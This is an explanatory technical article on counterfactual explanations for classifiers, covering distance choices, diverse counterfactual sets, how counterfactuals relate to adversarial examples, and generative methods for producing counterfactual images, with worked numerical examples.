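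Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that involve few features. Suppose a score is 2a + b and has to rise by 2. Measured by absolute changes, the smallest change is to raise only a, by 1. Measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, it is to raise a by 0.8 and b by 0.4, because squaring gives large changes more weight. People find a change to one feature easier to understand. Wachter and colleagues tried absolute changes on a diabetes model with eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. One woman's explanation mentioned only insulin, stating that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3.

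### Two models with the same heatmap

A very small example shows what a counterfactual can add to a heatmap. Four pixels in a row have the brightness values (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3), so they form light and dark stripes. Call the pixels a, b, c and d. Model 1 scores the picture's average brightness, and model 2 scores the contrast between the stripes:

model 1 = (a + b + c + d)/4 = 0.6
model 2 = (a − b + c − d)/4 = 0.3

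Changing any pixel by a small amount changes each model's score by a quarter of that amount. A heatmap of absolute gradients therefore gives every pixel ¼ for both models, so the two heatmaps are identical.

Now find the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that lowers each score by 0.2. For a linear score with weights w, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the answer as

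δ = (m / ‖w‖²) w,

where m is the required change in the score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The reason is that a step of a given length changes a linear score most if it points along the weights, so the shortest sufficient step must point that way too. Here m is −0.2 and ‖w‖² is 4 × 1/16 = ¼, so δ is −0.8w.

| | Change | New picture | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.4 |
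| Model 2 | (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2, +0.2) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.1 |

The counterfactual for model 1 is darker than the original, but its stripes are equally strong. The counterfactual for model 2 is as bright as the original, but its stripes are fainter. Comparing the pictures shows that model 1 responds to brightness and model 2 to contrast.

A heatmap that kept the signs of the gradients would also distinguish these models, because it would show four positive values for model 1 and alternating signs for model 2. In a linear model, the change that produces the nearest counterfactual is a multiple of the signed gradient, so the two contain the same information. This equivalence partly extends to neural networks, because most modern image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave like a linear model within each of many small regions. Elliott, Law and Russell point out in *Explaining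 Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that if an image and its nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance lie in the same region, the change between them is again a multiple of the gradient.

The signed gradient is no longer enough when the counterfactual lies in another region. Let model 3's score be the larger of two numbers: the average brightness, and the stripe contrast plus 0.2. For the original picture these are 0.6 and 0.5, so the score is 0.6. Since brightness is the larger number, model 3 has the same signed gradient as model 1. But darkening all four pixels equally lowers the score only to 0.5, because the contrast term then sets the score and further equal darkening has no effect. The smallest change that lowers the score to 0.4 is (−0.3, −0.1, −0.3, −0.1), which gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), a darker picture with weaker stripes. The search revealed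 the dependence on contrast because it continued until the score reached 0.4.

### How the distance changes the answer

Wachter and colleagues show how much depends on the distance with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are the student's earlier grade-point average, score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and race, which the dataset records only as black or white. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. These are the answers for two of the students:

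| Distance | White student, grade average 3.7, LSAT 48.0 | Black student, grade average 3.3, LSAT 28.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | −1.6, 45.9, white | 5.3, 28.9, white |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.4, 33.4, white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7, 32.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |

The network is the same in every row. Without scaling, the search tends to change the grade average, because a change of 5 grade points counts the same as a change of 5 exam points. It produces averages that no student can have. Scaling fixes this, and using absolute changes leaves the grade average unchanged.

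The table also shows that the network uses race. With absolute changes, both black students in the sample of five became white in their counterfactuals, while the three white students stayed white. The closest counterfactual would never change a feature that has no effect on the score, because doing so would only add to the distance. The network may still use race in scoring the white students, even though their counterfactuals leave it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only some of the features on which a decision depends.

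A counterfactual can mislead if it is close but not the closest. Freiesleben imagines a rejected loan applicant who receives a counterfactual that makes the same changes as the closest one but also changes her gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, and the other changes are enough to get the loan, but she would reasonably conclude that gender was part of the reason for the refusal. Software that stops at the first input to cross the decision boundary can therefore create false suspicions.

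### Ties, and sets of counterfactuals

Even with a fixed distance, several counterfactuals may be equally close. If distance for model 1 is the sum of absolute changes without scaling, the four pixels have to darken by 0.8 in total, divided among them in any way. Darkening every pixel by 0.2 is therefore the same distance as darkening only the first pixel from 0.9 to 0.1. The first explanation suggests that the model responds to overall brightness, and the second that it responds to the first pixel. Both are correct about what the model would do. If the first pixel varied more than the others in the training data, scaling by MAD would give changes to it less weight, and only the second counterfactual would be the closest.

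Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. One response is to show several counterfactuals, but Freiesleben considers it an open question which ones to show and how many.

There is a practical reason to show several as well. The closest counterfactual may change something that the applicant can't change. Wachter and colleagues already recommended offering a varied set, and suggested using the different dips that their search found from different starting points. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

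(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The loss is max(0, 1 − logit) when the desired outcome is the positive class. It falls to zero once the logit reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73. A loss that kept falling until the probability reached 1 would favor larger changes than the person needs to change the decision. The middle term keeps the counterfactuals near the original. For features with no natural scale, such as occupation, DiCE counts any change as a distance of 1.

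The last term rewards variety. K is a table with an entry for each pair of counterfactuals, equal to 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. With two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is

1 − 1/(1 + D)².

This is 0 if the two counterfactuals are identical, 0.75 if D is 1 and about 0.94 if D is 3. The reward rises quickly as they first move apart and then more and more slowly, so the middle term can stop them from moving too far away.

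Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on models of income, loan repayment, credit risk and reoffending, with 500 people from each dataset. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were distinct and changed the decision. When the researchers instead ran separate searches from random starting points, asking for ten counterfactuals per person in the reoffending data, most of the results were duplicates or failed to change the decision. DiCE's sets were more varied, but their members were further from the original person. Variety and closeness conflict, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ only set the balance between them. DiCE is still a standard baseline, used for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

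The income data included an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicted that she earned no more than $50,000. In one counterfactual, she was 34 and self-employed, with a doctorate. In another, she was 47 and married, with a white-collar job and a 33-hour week. Marriage appeared in three of the four counterfactuals, probably because married people in the data tended to earn more. The counterfactuals are useful for understanding the model, but they are a poor guide to how she could earn more.

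Mothilal and colleagues also estimated how much a set of counterfactuals reveals about the nearby decision boundary. As a stand-in for a human reader, they used a simple rule that gives each new case the label of the most similar example. The rule was given only the original person and at most ten counterfactuals, yet it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as accurately as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. Real readers may not generalise this way, so the result shows how much information the examples contain, not how much people get from them.

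### Why the nearest image is usually an adversarial example

A search for a counterfactual can change features that people understand, such as income or exam scores. When researchers run the same search on the pixels of a photograph, the result usually looks identical to the original, but the classifier labels it differently. Computer scientists had been producing such images, called adversarial examples, for several years before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations. They studied these images as a security problem because an attacker could use them to fool a classifier.

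Methods for finding counterfactuals are closely related to adversarial attacks. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues call such a change "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that DeepFool and the method of Wachter and colleagues give the same answer for a linear score, with suitable settings.

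Part of the reason that the answer is invisible is the number of pixels. Consider a linear classifier for greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Every weight has a size of 0.01, but some are positive and some negative. A photographed mole has a malignant logit of 3.5. Now change each pixel by two of the 255 steps of brightness that a screen can display, darker where the weight is positive and lighter where it is negative. Nobody would notice, but the logit falls by

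50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 3.9,

and the label becomes benign.

Suppose lightening the mole itself by 0.2 at each of 5,000 pixels would also have changed the label. The Euclidean length of that change is about 14.1, compared with about 1.8 for the invisible change. The image with the paler mole is therefore about eight times as far from the original, so a search for the nearest counterfactual will not return it.

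Deep networks are also vulnerable because each layer can amplify a change in the layer before, so a well-chosen small change may grow exponentially through the network. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a possible explanation for the success of attacks that change only one pixel, which the number of pixels in the image can't explain.

Freiesleben also argues that the nearest image with a different label is likely to be one on which the classifier is unreliable. Photographs of different classes are usually far apart and make up a tiny part of all possible inputs. Near any photograph are vast numbers of images, many of them realistic, that were not in the classifier's training data, and it has to assign one of a few labels to each.

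Researchers disagree about whether such images are accidents. Freiesleben cites work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that networks learn real patterns in the data that predict the label but that people don't notice. If so, an adversarial example may be a fully accurate explanation of the classifier. Either way, it correctly shows what the classifier would have done. But a dermatologist comparing the two pictures learns nothing about which attribute mattered.

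### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues distinguished adversarial attacks from counterfactual explanations in two ways. Attacks usually make small changes to many features, while a good explanation changes only a few. The altered images also lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't represent possible worlds. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe that space better.

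Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. One-pixel attacks change as few features as possible but explain nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. Browne and Swift conclude that the two are mathematically the same and differ only in what their features mean. "Your income was too low" is informative because people know what income is, but no one knows what it means for pixel 30,412 to be too dark.

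This explains the contrast between loans and photographs well, but it puts too much weight on single features. In the four-pixel example, no pixel means anything alone, yet fading stripes are easy to recognise. Freiesleben makes a similar objection, citing methods that produce understandable counterfactual images without first translating the pixels into concepts. He also notes that attacks exist for data whose features have plain meanings. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do.

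Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is always right. The nearest picture to a 3 that this classifier labels 9 would be a 9 that looks rather like a 3. That picture is a counterfactual, but no adversarial example exists, because the classifier never makes a mistake. He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with another label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attack to work.

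The argument shows that the concepts differ, but it is less helpful for choosing a method because one image can fit both concepts. In the mole example, the nearest input with another label looks just like the original photograph, so if the original label was right, the new one is wrong. The test also requires a true label for the altered image, which is easy to supply for a digit but hard for a mole. A biopsy could settle whether the photographed mole was malignant, but the paler version isn't a real mole that can be biopsied.

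Elliott and colleagues, who include one of the authors of the original counterfactual proposal, tried to change the search so that it would produce something more meaningful. They minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The target T is below zero so that the label changes. Cₗ is the output of layer l. The middle term penalises changes inside the network, which prevents the search from using a small change that grows from layer to layer.

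With this term, the changes gathered on the object instead of scattering over the image. Elliott and colleagues blurred the changes into a heatmap, drew a box around the brightest region and compared it with the labelled object in 2,000 photographs. The box missed the object in 43% of cases, compared with 46% without the middle term and 48% for Grad-CAM. But the changes were still invisible, which Elliott and colleagues take as evidence that amplification explains only part of the problem and the number of pixels explains the rest. Their method yields a somewhat better map of where the classifier is sensitive, but like other heatmaps it doesn't identify the attribute.

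### Requiring a realistic image

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, apply the attack to the short list of numbers from which a generator produces an image, instead of to the pixels. Every step therefore produces another image of the kind the generator has learned to make. With handwritten digits, the changes become visible and easy to describe. For example, a 4 turns into a 9 as its left prong curls over and extends.

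Most work on counterfactual images now requires, in some form, that the changed input have the target label, be close to the original and lie on the data manifold, the set of inputs that look like real data. A better distance formula alone is unlikely to exclude adversarial images. Freiesleben points out that they look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that matches human judgement would also rate them as very close. A rule that excludes unrealistic images is more likely to work, though it can't exclude an adversarial image that is realistic.

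For the same reason, the demand doesn't mathematically separate explanations from attacks. Some attacks also search through a generator to produce natural-looking images. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that one such attack and one realistic counterfactual method have the same objective if they use the same generator and every feature is free to change. In their experiments on tabular data, the outputs of these two methods were more alike than those of the other pairs they compared.

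The demand also changes the explanation's meaning from "the smallest change that would alter the output" to "the smallest such change among the images that a particular generator can produce." If a classifier relies on a faint texture that people can't see, a search that returns only visible changes will miss it. The generator can also introduce differences. When Goldwasser and Hooker passed photographs of faces through theirs, it altered the profile, eyes or hair in some of them before the search had changed anything. A viewer who compared the final image with the original photograph could mistake those alterations for reasons behind the classifier's decision.

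## How counterfactual images are made and checked

The simplest source of visible, realistic changes for a counterfactual image is another photograph. Later methods use generators, which can produce more convincing images.

### Swapping patches between photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts with a photograph that the classifier assigns to class c and a second photograph, the distractor, that it assigns to class c′. The method searches for the smallest set of patches in the first photograph that, when replaced with patches from the distractor, changes the prediction to c′.

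They make the swaps inside the network, after the last convolutional layer. The first part of the network, f, turns an image into a grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one patch. The second part, g, turns the grid into scores. The edited grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a)∘f(I) + a∘P f(I′),

where I is the original and I′ is the distractor. The list a contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go in any position. The goal is to change the prediction with as few 1s in a as possible.

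There are too many combinations to check, so the software makes one swap at a time. For photographs of birds, the grid is 7 by 7, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. The software tries every one, keeps the swap that most raises the log-probability of c′, and repeats until the prediction changes. Changing the prediction took an average of 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits. For a classifier of 200 bird species, it took an average of 7.4 swaps when the other species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar species.

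Some of the swaps are easy to interpret. In one photograph, the red spot on a red-winged blackbird's wing was hard to see, and the classifier mistook the bird for a bronzed cowbird. The best swap copied in a red spot from another blackbird. Other swaps are not easy to interpret, such as one in which the software replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

The method needs no generator, but its counterfactual is a grid of numbers rather than an image. Goyal and colleagues paste the patches together only for display. The pasted pictures often have mismatched poses, and the classifier might not assign them to c′.

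### Translating an image into the other class

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can produce a complete image. It consists of two networks that train together, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

CycleGAN uses two GANs to translate between two sets of images. For chest X-rays, generator G turns healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia, and generator F does the reverse. Hospitals don't have pairs of X-rays that differ only in the disease, so the training instead requires that a round trip return the original image. The penalty for failing to do so is

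‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁,

where x is a healthy X-ray, y is one with pneumonia and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. This encourages G to leave the ribs and heart alone, because F has to be able to restore them.

As Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual*, a standard CycleGAN learns how the two sets of images differ, which may not be what a particular classifier uses. They therefore add a term that depends on the classifier:

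‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + ‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖².

Here C gives the classifier's probabilities for healthy and pneumonia. If a healthy X-ray translated to pneumonia gets (0.3, 0.7), the penalty is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Another term penalises each generator for altering an image that already belongs to its target class.

Mertes and colleagues tested their method on 2,972 chest X-rays from a public pneumonia dataset, using a classifier with 91.7% accuracy. The classifier gave the translated image the other label in 94.68% of cases, compared with 37.75% for a CycleGAN without the classifier term. The new method changed the label more often for healthy lungs (99.77%) than for lungs with pneumonia (87.19%).

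The penalty reaches zero only when the classifier is certain of the new class, so the images can change more than is needed to flip the prediction. Mertes and colleagues chose this target so that people without medical training could see the difference. A high flip rate also doesn't show what caused the flip. Since the training rewards any change that moves the classifier's output, the generator could learn to add a faint adversarial pattern along with the visible change in the lungs.

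### Separating the attributes with StylEx

CycleGAN changes several attributes at once, so if a translated cat has rounder pupils and floppier ears, the viewer can't tell which change affected the score. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) designed StylEx to change one attribute at a time. It uses StyleGAN2, which generates an image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single attribute, such as the shape of the eyes.

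An ordinary StyleGAN2 may have no coordinate for the attribute that a classifier relies on, so StylEx includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder E summarises a photograph x as a list of numbers. The software appends the classifier's output C(x), converts the result into style coordinates and draws an image x′. The training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The adversarial loss makes x′ look real to a discriminator.
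- The regularisation loss is a standard part of StyleGAN2 that makes the image change smoothly as the coordinates change.
- The reconstruction loss, ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁, keeps x′ close to the photograph. LPIPS is a distance that compares images by their features in another network.
- The classifier loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D[C(x′)‖C(x)], is zero when the classifier gives both images the same probabilities. If it gives a photographed leaf a probability of 0.9 of being sick and the redrawn leaf only 0.5, the loss is about 0.51.

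The last loss prevents the generator from leaving out details that matter to the classifier. A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect the score. To find those that make a cat more dog-like, it works as follows:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier doesn't label as dogs. For each image, move each style coordinate up and then down, redraw the image and record the change in the dog logit.
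2. Average the changes over all the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the logit on average in both directions.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images whose logit rose by more than a set threshold, because this coordinate is enough to explain them.
5. Repeat with the remaining images until the list is long enough or no images remain.

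Without the fourth step, the list could fill up with coordinates that all work on the same easy images.

To explain one photograph, StylEx changes each selected coordinate and shows the changes that affect the classifier's output most. It can also combine changes one at a time until the label changes. For one sick leaf, three changes each had little effect on the probability, but together they made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

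Lang and colleagues measured how often changing at most ten coordinates flipped the prediction, using 1,000 images for each classifier:

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
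| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to flip the label, but changing 40 flipped it in 94% of images.

The attributes were also mostly recognisable. After watching animations of a coordinate changing, people picked out another animation of the same coordinate 92% to 98% of the time. Everyone who described the top coordinate for perceived age used the word "glasses".

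### Running the classifier backwards

StylEx has to search for a change that works. With an invertible network, whose layers can all run in reverse without losing information, a formula gives the change directly. Suppose an invertible network φ turns an image x into features z = φ(x), and the classifier's logit is wᵀz + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to the features and running the network backwards produces the image

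x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The logit for the new image is

wᵀ(z + αw) + b = (wᵀz + b) + αwᵀw,

so it rises by exactly αwᵀw. To reach a logit of 0, set α to minus the original logit divided by wᵀw. For example, with two features, weights of (3, 4) and a logit of 5, wᵀw is 25 and α is −0.2. The features change by (−0.6, −0.8), and the logit falls by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

This is the formula for the nearest counterfactual of a linear model, applied to features instead of pixels. The classifier's own layers produce the image, so there is no separate generator that could introduce irrelevant changes or fail to render something the classifier uses.

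But the method works only for classifiers built to be invertible, and most networks aren't, because they discard information from layer to layer. The formula also doesn't guarantee a realistic image, since z + αw may be far from the features of any real photograph. The change follows w, so it alters every feature with a nonzero weight and, unlike StylEx, doesn't separate attributes.

### Steering a diffusion model

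Most recent methods use diffusion models, which produce more realistic images than earlier generators. Researchers train a diffusion model by mixing real images with random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

and teaching a network to predict the noise. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the image gradually disappears. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step.

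To make a counterfactual, the software adds only enough noise to hide the details of a photograph, then removes it while steering the result towards another class. At each step it draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with mean

μ(x_t) − Σ(x_t)∇L,

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model would use without steering. The loss L combines the classifier's error on the target class with measures of how far the image has moved from the original. Subtracting its gradient pushes the image towards the target class, while the diffusion model keeps it realistic.

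The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one may be meaningless. DiME, a 2022 method by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, therefore runs a second denoising process at every step to produce a clean image for the classifier. This takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual, according to Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*.

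Faster methods estimate the clean image in one step by solving the mixing formula for x:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.64 and a pixel with brightness 0.5 has received noise of 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the formula returns 0.5, but if it predicts 0.9, the formula returns 0.575. The error grows with the amount of noise, because the formula divides by a smaller number.

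### Limiting where the edit can go

A steered diffusion model can change any part of the picture, so it may also alter the hair and the background when it is steered to add a smile. RCSB, which Sobieski and colleagues published in 2025, allows changes only within a region that it selects in advance using integrated gradients. The region stays fixed, even though the pixels that matter can shift as the mouth changes shape.

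*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) selects the region again at every step. It calculates the gradient of the classification loss for each pixel and forms a mask from the pixels with the largest values, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other tasks. Outside this mask, it restores the original photograph with the appropriate amount of noise. A second, smaller mask controls which changes appear in the clean image given to the classifier. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

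*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) no longer changes the noise level during the edit. With a lot of noise, changes can spread anywhere, while with very little the model can hardly change the expression. FiRe uses an intermediate mixture of 60% image and 40% noise and makes up to 15 updates, stopping when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Once a region enters the mask for the noisy image, it stays in so that a half-finished smile isn't erased. In an ablation without masks, holding the noise level fixed reduced but didn't eliminate changes to hair and background.

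CLEAR (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) edits a compressed version of the image. Its generator is a flow-matching model, which is related to diffusion models and predicts the direction v from the current noisy state towards a realistic image. The classifier's gradient supplies a second direction, u, towards the target class. If the two conflict, CLEAR splits u into a part directly opposite to v and a part at right angles to v, and weakens only the opposing part. For v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 3), it reduces the −1 to about −0.37 and keeps the 3. Completely removing the opposing part lowered the flip rate on smiles from 99.6% to 95.6%, while leaving it at full strength made the images less realistic.

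The groups tested their methods on smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of face images. FID measures how much the edited images collectively differ from real ones, so lower is better. The next column shows the average number of facial attributes that changed.

| Method | Where it can edit | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Whole image | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
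| RCSB | Fixed region | 3.04 | 1.22 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | Region updated at each step | 2.51 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | Region updated, with earlier parts kept | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% |
| CLEAR | Region updated, in a compressed image | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

The difference is much larger for varied photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, one task was to turn sorrel horses into zebras and back. DiME flipped none of the predictions, while RCSB flipped 94.7%, MaskDiME 99.7% and CLEAR 99.9%. FiRe was tested on erasing pacemakers from chest X-rays in the CheXpert dataset. It flipped every prediction with an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

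All of these masks are heatmaps. RCSB uses integrated gradients, MaskDiME uses gradients, FiRe uses SmoothGrad and CLEAR uses Grad-CAM. If the heatmap misses a region that the classifier relies on, the counterfactual can't show a change there. An edit limited to 5% of the pixels also can't change the lighting of a whole photograph. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place when there are many classes. The edits in the table are tidy partly because of the restriction, so they don't prove that the classifier ignores everything outside the mask.

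### Editing the features of a foundation model

Many new classifiers are a thin layer on top of a foundation model, a large network that someone else trained on a broad collection of data. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (October 2026) presented DiDAE, a method for such models, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. DiDAE edits the foundation model's features and then uses a diffusion model to draw an image from the edited features.

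DiDAE starts with a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the feature space, each of which ideally corresponds to one attribute. It approximates the classifier by a linear score, P(z) = wᵀz + b. Moving the features a distance δ along direction vₖ changes this score by δwᵀvₖ, so the distance to the decision boundary is

δ* = −P(z) / wᵀvₖ.

In the earlier example, with weights (3, 4) and a score of 5, the shortest step to the boundary changed both features and had length 1. Changing only the first feature takes a step of −5/3, and changing only the second takes −5/4. Both steps are longer, but each produces a picture in which only one thing has changed.

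The formula only predicts whether an edit can work. To make the edit, the software moves the feature to the lowest or highest value found in a set of real images, which limits how strange the result can look. When DiDAE ranks directions by their effect on a classifier, it then runs the real classifier on the finished image. A flip counts only if the classifier's prediction changes and the foundation model's features show that the intended attribute changed.

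Bender, Kunz and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. One of the highest-ranked directions had the automatic label "tracks", and 40 edits along it passed both tests. The label was misleading, because the pictures showed that the direction stood for a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. After the researchers retrained the classifier with such edits, its average accuracy across images with and without this view rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

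DiDAE doesn't calculate gradients for each image, which makes it up to 2,000 times as fast as earlier methods. In the first version of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), it produced about 64 counterfactuals per second on simple synthetic images, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier method. But only 17.5% of its attempts gave a valid flip, compared with 36% for the slower method. The October version sets the size of each edit differently, and its counterfactuals match or exceed those of earlier methods on three benchmark datasets.

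### What the generator adds and what it can't draw

All of these methods except patch swapping and invertible networks rely on a separate generator, so the image depends on the generator as well as the classifier. This dependence is the main weakness of counterfactual images, and it can mislead in two ways.

A generator may add changes that the classifier ignores. Some appear before any editing, like the altered faces in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments. CLEAR prevents such changes outside its mask by pasting the original pixels back at the end. Without that step, small differences appeared in the background, which the classifier's guidance wasn't supposed to change. As the CLEAR paper notes, pasting doesn't show that the mask was in the right place.

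Other additions come from correlations in the generator's training data. If most blond people in that data are women wearing makeup, a generator that darkens someone's hair may also remove the makeup and make the face look more masculine. The viewer can't tell whether the classifier uses gender or the generator has learned to change gender along with hair color. Editing the hair and face separately and running the classifier on each version would help to settle this.

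Running the classifier on the unedited reconstruction also helps separate the effect of the edit from the effect of redrawing the image. Suppose the classifier's malignant logit for a mole is 4 in the original photograph, 3.1 after the generator redraws it without any edit, and −1 in the counterfactual. The redrawing accounts for 0.9 of the fall and the edit for 4.1.

Conversely, a generator may be unable to draw the attribute that matters. In the StylEx experiments on retinal images, the generator that Lang and colleagues trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking retinas, and none of the 1,000 predictions flipped. When they included the classifier in training, all 1,000 flipped. An auditor who had only the first generator might have concluded that no visible attribute affected the classifier. Auditors can therefore learn little about a classifier from a failed search unless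 they know that the generator can draw the relevant detail.

Including the classifier in training solves this problem, but as with GANterfactual, the classifier's decision may then flip because of an invisible change added along with the visible one.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that the field has focused too much on making realistic images with small changes. An explanation has to show what the classifier uses, and this matters more than how good the picture looks. They adapt three requirements that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems, an older kind of software based on hand-written rules.

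Fidelity means the change is plausible and the classifier responds to it strongly and consistently. A classifier's score can have small, accidental dips even among realistic images, so realism alone doesn't ensure fidelity. A search for the smallest change tends to end in one of these dips, and the resulting image shows little about how the classifier behaves in general.

A counterfactual image is understandable if it changes few attributes, which can conflict with making the smallest change. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues would rather change the mouth decisively than make many faint changes across the image.

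Sufficiency means the explanation gives enough information to act on, which usually requires several different counterfactuals. If a classifier relies on both a hat and a bow tie, a developer who sees only the hat removed will fix only the reliance on the hat.

Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, has a mechanism for each requirement. It first trains a second network to imitate the classifier, using techniques that smooth out the accidental dips. It then follows the gradient of this smoother copy, passing the gradient through a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. After every step it restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change, and it stops once the original classifier's prediction flips. For the next counterfactual, it rules out the changes it has already used. If the first picture removed the bow tie, the second has to keep it and change something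 else.

The method found two ways to flip the prediction of a blond-hair classifier: changing the hair colour and changing features associated with gender. The second showed that the classifier relied on a shortcut. In a test on synthetic images, the method succeeded on only 2% of them without the smoothing, compared with 100% for the full version.

### The checks in use

The flip rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier's prediction changes. Adversarial examples also change the prediction, so a high flip rate is not evidence that the visible change caused the flip.

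Researchers usually measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They run the real and generated images through a standard network and compare the means and spreads of the resulting features. For a single feature, the formula is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation in each set. With means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 3, the distance is 2. Because most of a counterfactual image is usually identical to the original, FID can look good regardless of the quality of the edit. A variant called sFID reduces this bias by comparing counterfactuals made from half of the photographs with the other half.

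There are several measures of similarity to the original. For faces, researchers check whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person. For other photographs, they compare the two images' features in a general-purpose network. They also count how many named attributes changed, which is the measure in the CelebA-HQ table. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues instead use the score

1 − average change / largest change,

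where the average leaves out the largest change. If one attribute changes by 4 and three others by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the score is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. If all four change equally, it is 0. These measures depend on the list of attributes, so a change that isn't on the list goes unnoticed. A low score isn't always a fault either, since the classifier may really depend on several attributes at once.

A typical adversarial example would do well on all of these checks, so detecting it requires a different kind of test.

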